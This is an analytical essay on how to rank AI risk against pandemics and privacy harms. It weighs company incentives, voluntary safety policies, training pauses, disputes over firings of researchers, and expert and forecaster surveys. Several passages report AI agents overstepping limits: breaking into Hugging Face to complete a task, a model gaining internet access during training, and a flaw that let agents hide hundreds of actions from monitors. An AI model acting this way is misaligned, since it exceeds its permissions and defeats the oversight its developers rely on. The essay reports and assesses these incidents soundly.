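Chatbots now routinely answer questions about stories, which would have surprised many researchers in 2019. Their ability to understand films is less clear. Marcus argues that METR's graph doesn't show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. AI also lags in everyday common sense. In ShellBench, a test that uses simulated emails, calendars and chats, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Even the highest scorer, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs.

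Progress in AI's understanding has been startling for text, mathematics and unfamiliar games, but much less so for common sense, which Davis cared about most. He said that startling progress would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder. There is now enough evidence of it that someone who held his views in 2019 should expect advanced AI sooner.

Davis thought it "wildly unlikely" that certain kinds of AI would inherently turn to their own purposes, though he could imagine it. The incidents are weaker evidence on this point, because the Hugging Face agents were pursuing something connected with their assigned task, and there is no sign in METR's account of malice or of a lasting aim of their own.

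But breaking into a real company to understand a test is the kind of act Davis expected common sense to prevent. A capable system can be dangerous without a purpose of its own if it will do almost anything to complete its task, so this criterion is partly met.

Davis was thinking of the many people who write harmful software for fun when he spoke of uncontrolled development. But the most capable systems still come from a few companies that governments can identify. One of them, OpenAI, has paused training and held back a release over safety concerns.

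But those companies are not under firm outside control. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. At the time, METR's researchers were at his company, where they found that its progress had doubled in speed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

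Outside evaluators still depend on AI companies for access. A regulator with a legal right to inspect could have checked the figures that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

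## What researchers' incentives do and do not show

Until regulators can inspect AI companies, the public has to rely on people who have something to gain or lose. Some sceptics argue that developers want their systems to work safely, so they will add safeguards voluntarily. Others say that people who warn about AI gain money, attention or favourable laws. Critics of the industry reply that people who reassure the public are protecting their salaries, their shares and their freedom from regulation.

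The argument about safeguards is a prediction about what companies will do, so their conduct can test it. The two accusations are about whom to believe, and both can be true, since a company may exaggerate what its product will do in ten years while playing down what it has done recently.

### Why a company might want safe AI

Plaisted told Kruel that people would worry so much about the misuse of intelligent computers that they would take precautions. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix problems before release, because a company whose agents break into its customers' computers will lose those customers and may face lawsuits.

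Companies have taken some precautions voluntarily. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

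Companies have a weaker commercial incentive to prevent harm to outsiders than harm to customers. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and the company pays, but nearly all of the expected harm from a model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic falls on people who never bought it. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risk because others bear much of the harm.

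The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues see moral hazard in this division. Air passengers similarly depend on engineers, but aviation has compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, for which AI has few equivalents.

### Why it is costly to slow down alone

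Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. Six more weeks of testing would cut either model's chance of causing a disaster from 3% to 2%. The disaster would cost the world $2 trillion but the company only $200 billion, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. (These figures are invented.) The testing is therefore worth $20 billion to the world and $2 billion to the company.

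If one company tests its model while the other releases, the company that tests loses $5 billion of business and ends up $3 billion worse off. Both companies make this calculation, so neither tests and both release their models early.

If both companies waited, customers couldn't switch to the other's product. Each company might then lose only $1 billion from the delay and gain $2 billion in safety, leaving it $1 billion better off. But a company that broke the agreement while its rival was still testing could win $4 billion of extra business. It would be better off breaking the agreement unless the penalty were more than $3 billion.

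Saeri and colleagues make the same point about real developers. A company that restricts a dangerous ability or protects its models from theft pays for this itself, while the benefit goes to society. They conclude that voluntary action isn't enough and that regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could make companies bear more of the cost of the risks they take.

An executive who would die along with everyone else has a strong reason to avoid extinction, whatever happens to the company's shares. That reason is much weaker if he believes a less careful rival will build the same system anyway.

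### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that if it slowed down and its competitors didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

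As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since it might then have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. The absence of a declaration was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless. Williams and Freund are less critical. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise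 it wouldn't keep.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. It also said it would try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar. But Williams and Freund note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to remove from its reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July, which shows how easily a company can strengthen or weaken a voluntary policy.

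The February decision is strong evidence against relying on good intentions alone. Anthropic worries about AI more openly than most of its competitors, yet it still concluded that it shouldn't promise to stop while they continued. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

Six months later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI did slow down. For two weeks in August it stopped trial-and-error training of models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI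 Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up at the same time.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October.

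Some weaknesses came to light only later. On 22 October the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

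In late September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions show that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But a model that doesn't stay within its limits is also hard to sell, and OpenAI had already been publicly embarrassed. If the commercial version of Plaisted's argument is right, a company will be careful in exactly these circumstances. A harder test is whether a company will delay a profitable product over a danger its customers might never notice.

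Anthropic came closer to passing that test on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. He said no safety incident had prompted these steps. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

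Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Mathur puts Chinese developers six to twelve months behind, so the same delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over them. Amodei still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

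Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. Its share price rose on news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors reward caution, slowing down may cost less than in the example of the two companies. But one rise in a share price is weak evidence of this, because investors may have expected a longer delay or hoped that competitors would slow down too.

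### A promise without a penalty

A joint agreement is the obvious answer to a race. On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is supposed to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work.

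This could help, since a company that can see its rivals keeping their promises has less reason to break its own. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, so outsiders may find it hard to compare the results. The accord also creates no legal penalty for breaking a promise, and in the two-company example, promises fail without such a penalty.

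Bill Gates dismissed voluntary measures of this kind in August, before the signing, asking, "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" In November Amodei also went beyond the accord, calling for compulsory testing and for regulators who can block a company's releases and even its internal training.

Plaisted was right that people would adopt safeguards. Companies have spent money on them and accepted delays of a few weeks, mostly after something went visibly wrong. Nothing in 2026 shows that a company would give up its lead for years to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

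### What people gain by warning

Andrew Ng suggested in *Existential Risk?* that attention to extinction suits technology companies. He cited Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic*, who called AI doom talk "a decoy". The rules Ng thought regulators were neglecting, on privacy, transparency and competition, could reduce those companies' profits.

Warning that a product might destroy the world may also help a company by making the product sound powerful, which could impress investors. Warnings may also lead to regulation, which can protect large companies from small ones. In an invented example, safety tests that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when large companies shape rules to suit themselves.

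Anthropic is an obvious company to suspect of warning about AI for its own benefit, because it presents itself as careful, asks for legislation, and saw its shares rise when it announced a delay. However, the law that Amodei wants would let regulators stop Anthropic's own training and limit its use of AI to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he had the company to promote. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that his warnings have also put him at odds with the White House, the Pentagon and much of the industry.

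A rule that helps large companies can still be a good one. Expensive drug trials favour big pharmaceutical firms, but they also keep some dangerous drugs off the market. The possibility of regulatory capture is a reason to examine the details of a proposed law, such as whether it exempts small developers of harmless models, and to involve people outside the industry in writing it.

### What people gain by reassuring

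Gates makes the opposite accusation. He told *The New York Times* that people who understand AI are "very worried" in private, but most executives won't admit it because they are trying to raise "the next trillion dollars". He thinks they are responding to ordinary market incentives. He also complains that the industry has ignored milestones that it once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control.

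Gates's claim is hard to check because he named no companies and was describing private conversations. It also overstates how quiet the industry has been. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed both the 2023 statement on extinction and the June letter to Congress. Gates could still be right about other executives, or about what these three leave out. They may find it easier to sign a general warning than to tell investors about a fault in a product they sell.

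Gates admitted that his wealth and his record as the aggressive head of Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 and says he no longer has a company's profits to protect. His warning also goes against what he has spent most of his life promoting. But he was publicising a long essay at the time and stood to gain attention.

The accusation fits some sceptics better than others. Ng quotes Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, comparing fear of AI to earlier moral panics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the *Noema* essay against making extinction a priority, was a senior researcher at Google. But he and his co-authors also asked regulators to act on surveillance, which Google was unlikely to welcome. Littman and Davis were university professors and had less to lose from regulation than a company does, although their field benefits when the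 public isn't afraid of it.

### Speaking at a personal cost

Someone who gives up money to issue a warning is harder to accuse of profiting from it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. This is good evidence that he believed what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right.

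In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Many of them presumably have pay or shares that depend on rapid progress, so the letter went against their financial interest. But each signer probably risked little, because an employer can't easily punish hundreds of people and a slowdown across the industry needn't put any one company behind. The letter also doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign thought.

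The letter's term for such a slowdown, "pacing", came from Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired her and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

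OpenAI denies this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The company said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. In its full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also agreed with the researchers that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor its models. Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email, which she could still reach because the IT department hadn't removed her access.

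The dispute provides little evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it affects what the public is likely to hear. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the remaining staff's silence is weaker evidence that there are no serious problems, whatever OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them.

### How much a motive should count

A motive can be a reason to trust a person's word less, but it doesn't refute their argument. Bengio's method of multiplying four probabilities gives the same answer whether or not he gains from publishing it, and anyone who doubts the result can dispute the probabilities. Motives matter more when nobody else can check a claim, as with Gates's private conversations or a company's summary of its unpublished tests.

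Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much weight to give an interested witness. Suppose a listener thinks 10% of new AI models are dangerous. A campaigner warns about 90% of the dangerous models but also about 80% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, he warns about 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 720 of the 900 safe ones:

90 ÷ (90 + 720) = 11%

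His warning should raise the listener's estimate for a particular model from 10% to only 11%. If he warned about 10% of the safe models, there would be 90 false warnings instead of 720, and the same warning would raise the estimate to 50%. A motive to warn matters because it makes false warnings more common.

Reassurance works the same way. If a company would call its model safe 95% of the time when it was safe and 90% of the time when it was dangerous, its announcement that the model is safe should lower the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to about 9.5%. But if the campaigner who warns about nearly everything says nothing about a model, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

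Discounting a warning leaves the listener's estimate of the risk close to where it was, at 10% in this example, and gives no reason to lower it to zero. Someone who dismisses every warning as hype still needs separate evidence to conclude that AI is safe.

Ten warnings as weak as the campaigner's would raise the estimate to about 27% if they came from people who had each judged the model independently. But people who work at the same companies and read the same essays don't judge independently, so a letter with a thousand signatures is much weaker evidence than a thousand separate opinions.

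Nobody knows anyone's exact rate of false warnings, but a track record gives some idea of it. METR, for example, has both backed and criticised Anthropic's statements about risk. An organisation that sometimes reassures and sometimes warns gives listeners more information than one that always does one or the other.

Anthropic's account of biological risk is credible for a similar reason. It includes statements that a company interested only in hype, or only in reassurance, would have left out. Anthropic says its models pass so many quick tests that it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. It also says that these tests don't show that the risk is high, and that a laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results.

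### Pandemic and privacy researchers have motives too

Anyone who discounts AI researchers' warnings because of their funding should do the same for people who study pandemics and privacy. A group that works to prevent pandemics raises money more easily when people fear one. Gates, whose foundation works on infectious disease, has a reason to stress the danger of bioterrorism. Virologists who work with dangerous viruses have a reason to play down the risk, because they could face tighter rules if the public decided that a laboratory had caused COVID-19.

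Good methods reduce the need to guess at researchers' motives. Hong and colleagues, who fixed their statistical plan in advance, found no clear benefit to novices from AI. Someone trying to raise money for protection against AI-aided attacks would have hoped for a different result.

Some sources on privacy harms also have financial interests. Lawyers earn fees from data breaches, and advertisers profit when people don't worry about tracking. Aim Security, which found the Microsoft Copilot flaw, benefits when people worry about such flaws. Microsoft's decision to fix the flaw is stronger evidence that it was real than Aim's own claims, because Microsoft had a reason to deny it.

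Surveys that cover several risks also have potential conflicts of interest. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say this didn't influence the results. Some of the experts surveyed may also have had commercial or policy interests in AI. But their answers were anonymous, so none of them could win public attention by giving a frightening one.

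Researchers' incentives add more uncertainty to estimates of AI risk than to estimates for natural pandemics or data breaches. The need for funding doesn't explain the recorded deaths from COVID-19, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic depend much more on personal judgement. Some of the people making those forecasts benefit from raising alarm and others from playing down the risk, so these incentives are a reason to widen the range of plausible risk in both directions.

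## How experts and forecasters rank the risks side by side

None of the main studies had the same people judge advanced AI, pandemics and privacy harms on one scale, which makes a ranking of all three harder to trust. One large panel compared AI risks, including loss of privacy, with one another. Forecasters in a separate contest compared AI with dangerous pathogens but didn't consider privacy.

### Twenty-four AI risks by 2030

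Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries for their Delphi survey. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had written at least three substantial pieces about it. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Each expert did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

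Under business as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to about 12%. The estimates also fell for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, by eight points to 9%, and for AI concentrating power in a few hands, from 18% to 11%.

With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and loss of privacy wasn't among the five above 10%, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. That is about two to seven percentage points below the chance for dangerous capabilities.

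One expert who rated privacy risks expected large leaks to happen often as people connect AI models to more private files and keep more logs. A catastrophe would require someone to link data from several parts of the economy and exploit it for a long time, which the expert thought "possible but rare". The expert also expected better protection to make the worst leaks less likely, but ordinary ones to stay common because more people would be using AI.

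### What counted as a catastrophe

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, has published the scale the experts used. It covers ten kinds of harm and defines the catastrophic level for privacy as a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". A breach affecting more than a million people is one level lower, so even the attack on Change Healthcare was not a privacy catastrophe by this standard. The 5% to 10% is therefore mostly an estimate of the tail risk and is a poor measure of everyday privacy harms.

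But the experts were also supposed to choose the highest level that any of the ten kinds of harm reached, so a series of leaks that cost more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if they didn't lead to a surveillance state.

A loss of $100 billion is far less serious than a million deaths, the other main threshold. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths, one-seventieth of a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match. For example, they place permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, although they think it might be closer to 100 million.

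Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already caused more damage than that in a year. Ordinary crime may reach even the higher threshold. In a written comment on yearly losses from scams, one expert treated $20 billion as catastrophic, presumably because five such years add up to $100 billion. On that reading, "catastrophic" would cover steady losses from crime as well as a pandemic. Identity theft in the United States cost $16.4 billion in 2021, which is most of the way to $20 billion.

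### Doubts about the percentages

The questionnaire's format may have raised the estimates. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are offered. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is, given 100 points to divide among five boxes, might put about 20 in each, which is close to what the panel gave catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities.

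Ignorance can't explain all the answers, since the averages differed between risks and fell when the experts considered mitigations. But it may help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% even for AI that exposes people to toxic content. One expert thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe but still gave it a few percentage points of probability, because AI tools are improving fast and the world is so connected.

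Another reason for caution is that the panel may be unrepresentative. Saeri and colleagues could track two of the four methods they used to recruit people, and only 20% of the 826 people invited by those two methods completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't.

The experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of these, 106 claimed expertise in privacy, 120 in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm. A difference between the ratings of two risks may therefore partly reflect who rated them. For example, if privacy specialists are calmer by temperament than weapons specialists, privacy will look safer.

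One question avoids this problem because all 272 experts could choose from the full list. When asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. Loss of privacy was not in the top five, but the combined entry for disinformation and malicious surveillance came third, at 22.1%. If surveillance counts as a privacy harm, privacy could be said to rank near the top, though it is unclear how many of those experts had surveillance in mind.

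The survey's rankings also depend on which measure is used. Besides the chance of catastrophe, the study gives an average severity, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* shows how to calculate it. Each severity level gets a number from 1 to 5, and the average weights each number by its probability. A risk certain to cause severe harm (4) would score 4, higher than the 3.5 for a risk with even odds of minor harm (2) and catastrophe (5), even though only the second risk could be catastrophic.

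The average treats each step up the scale as equal, but level 3 covers up to 99 deaths and level 4 up to a million. This is how competitive dynamics (a race between developers) could tie with dangerous capabilities for the highest average, 3.49, even though its chance of catastrophe was five percentage points lower. For anyone interested in rare disasters, the probability of the top level is more useful than the average.

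The percentages also can't simply be combined. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the outcomes probably overlap.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

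Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results. He wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If not, AI may not have added to the danger, and people may associate it with every danger only because it is becoming part of nearly everything.

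An expert on the panel had a similar difficulty with AI systems that work worse for some groups than others, and asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. For instance, a formula that underestimates some patients' kidney disease can keep them from getting a transplant, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that those patients would never get. The survey asked about harm "from" each risk, which could mean either.

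This matters a good deal when comparing AI with pandemics, which the survey left out unless AI helped cause them. By the usual estimates, four fast-moving pandemics since 1900 have each killed more than a million people: influenza in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and COVID-19. That is about one every thirty years, or roughly a 15% chance in any five years. Including HIV, which has killed tens of millions more slowly, would raise the figure.

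The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is higher than the 15% for natural pandemics, but it includes catastrophes that kill nobody. If more than about a third of the 21.5% came from financial losses, political collapse and other harms without mass death, natural pandemics would be more likely to cause a million deaths by 2030. The survey doesn't show whether this is so, because the experts didn't divide their estimates by type of harm.

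### A contest that included pathogens

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered risks from AI and from both natural and engineered pathogens. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their answers. They could win prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

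The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The table gives each group's median forecasts by 2100. In the rows for AI and pathogens, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
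| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought all these disasters much less likely than the experts did, but both groups ranked AI above engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' gap was especially wide for extinction, which they thought AI was 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause. Their forecasts support the claim that the chance of an AI catastrophe is low, but not the claim that engineered pathogens are the greater threat. Including natural pathogens, which the tournament covered in separate questions, would narrow the gap for catastrophe but add very little to the risk of extinction.

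The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters are easy to confuse. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write that forecasters in the tournament gave a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

For the period to 2030, the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 to 2,000 times as high. Much of the difference must come from the thresholds, since the tournament's 800 million deaths is 800 times the panel's one million, and the tournament had no financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues say their panel's answers agree with those on forecasting websites to within a factor of ten, but that is a loose standard, since for a figure of 10% it allows anything from 1% to 100%.

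### Why the two groups stayed apart

Four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either group's view of AI, although people who share evidence and trust each other's judgement should end up closer together. One reason may be that nobody expects to be scored on a forecast for 2100. In a later paper on the results, Karger and colleagues suggested that people look harder for evidence that supports their own side when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing correction. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

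The two groups were also recruited differently. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard AI as a leading danger. Some experts had presumably chosen their field because they were already worried. The experts' median is therefore not what a random selection of well-informed people would have said, though that doesn't make the experts wrong.

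Rosenberg and colleagues studied this disagreement in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They brought together 11 people who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 20%, and 11 who put it at around 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the groups' estimates were almost as far apart as before, although each group could describe the other's reasons. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century, because the sceptics mostly expected drastic change to take longer.

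The period a forecast covers is therefore crucial. A sceptic who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2200s agrees with a worried expert about what such machines could do, but disagrees about when. Evidence that AI is improving faster than expected should change the sceptic's mind more than another argument about whether superintelligence would be safe.

AI companies have since reported reaching one milestone earlier than either group in the tournament expected. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

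The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics is a reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, but not necessarily to the experts' level. The experts also predicted progress that was too slow, and a good forecast about mathematics doesn't show that someone is right about extinction. Doubling the superforecasters' 0.38% would still give less than 1%, but that would mean about 62 million expected deaths at today's population, far more than in any recorded pandemic except perhaps those of 1918 and the Middle Ages.

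### Asking researchers what worries them

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people than a forecasting contest, but their results depend heavily on the question. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their greatest worry, 4.0% named privacy and 3% named existential risk. But only about 4% of the people invited completed the survey, so the order could have been reversed if one type of researcher was even slightly more likely to reply.

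*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15% of those contacted took part. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

This 5% isn't comparable with the 3% who named existential risk as their greatest worry. Those researchers were answering an open question, so they named what was already on their minds. The 5% came from a direct question about extinction, and a researcher who had never thought about extinction could write down that number just to fill in the form.

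Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how concerned they were about a list of possible harms, and the answers are the closest thing to a comparison between engineered pandemics and surveillance. Some 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share were as concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Even more, 86%, had this level of concern about false information, including faked videos.

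The tie suggests that AI researchers don't think they must choose between worrying about pathogens and surveillance. It doesn't show that they consider the two equally likely or equally bad, since a respondent could be extremely concerned about everything on the list. Both items are about misuse of AI, so neither measures researchers' concern about natural pandemics or ordinary data breaches.

### Does asking about extinction shape the answer?

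Critics argue that surveys like this one influence the answers they collect. A person asked for the percentage chance of extinction may assume the chance is large enough to be worth expressing as a percentage. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a *Scientific American* article published soon after the results, raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm.

The survey's results support part of this criticism. Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from any future AI advances, but 10% for extinction from people's inability to control advanced AI. These estimates can't both be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Mentioning it probably brought a vivid story to mind, which made extinction seem more likely.

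Both medians are also round numbers that people use to mean "unlikely, but not negligible". A third version of the question, limited to the next hundred years, also had a median of 5%. If researchers had calculated carefully, adding a deadline should have lowered the figure at least a little.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's organisers found a much larger effect in a separate survey of American college graduates. When they asked for a percentage, the typical estimate of the risk of extinction was a few per cent. When they asked for odds and gave the chances of rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, it was below one in a million. Practised forecasters are probably harder to sway, but a fall of that size shows that a member of the public who writes "5%" may not hold any particular belief about the probability.

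The examples could bias the answers too. Someone shown a list of freak accidents may conclude that extinction is about as unlikely, just as someone shown a percentage scale may settle on 5%. So the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. The best protection is to ask the question in several ways and see which conclusions hold each time.

Grace and colleagues' survey shows that a large minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so the respondents were not simply pessimists.

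### How the order changes

The table below collects the main figures. "Past record" refers to the four pandemics since 1900, and the Delphi figures assume pragmatic mitigations. An empty cell means that respondents were not asked or that the record has no comparable figure.

| Source | What counts | Period | Advanced AI | Pandemics | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | A million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent | 2025–2030 | 12% (dangerous capabilities) | | 5–10% |
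| Past record | A million deaths | Any five years | | 15% (natural) | |
| Tournament superforecasters | Death of a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% (engineered) | |
| Tournament experts | Death of a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 12% | 3% (engineered) | |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% (engineered) | |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 1% (engineered) | |
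| O'Donovan and colleagues' AI researchers | Share naming it as their greatest worry | None given | 3% (existential risk) | | 4.0% |

Replacing superforecasters with experts multiplies the AI figures by six to eight, but AI still ranks above engineered pathogens. Changing the threshold affects the ranking more. Pandemics rank highest at a million deaths, where they have a long record, and fall relative to the other risks as the threshold rises towards extinction. Privacy ranks above AI only in the last row, where people named a worry instead of estimating a probability, and the gap is one percentage point.

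The same panel could fill most of the empty cells by estimating deaths from natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and AI separately, and by giving surveillance its own entry. It would also need a second measure for privacy harms, such as the number of people living under total surveillance, because a count of deaths would rank them last almost by definition.
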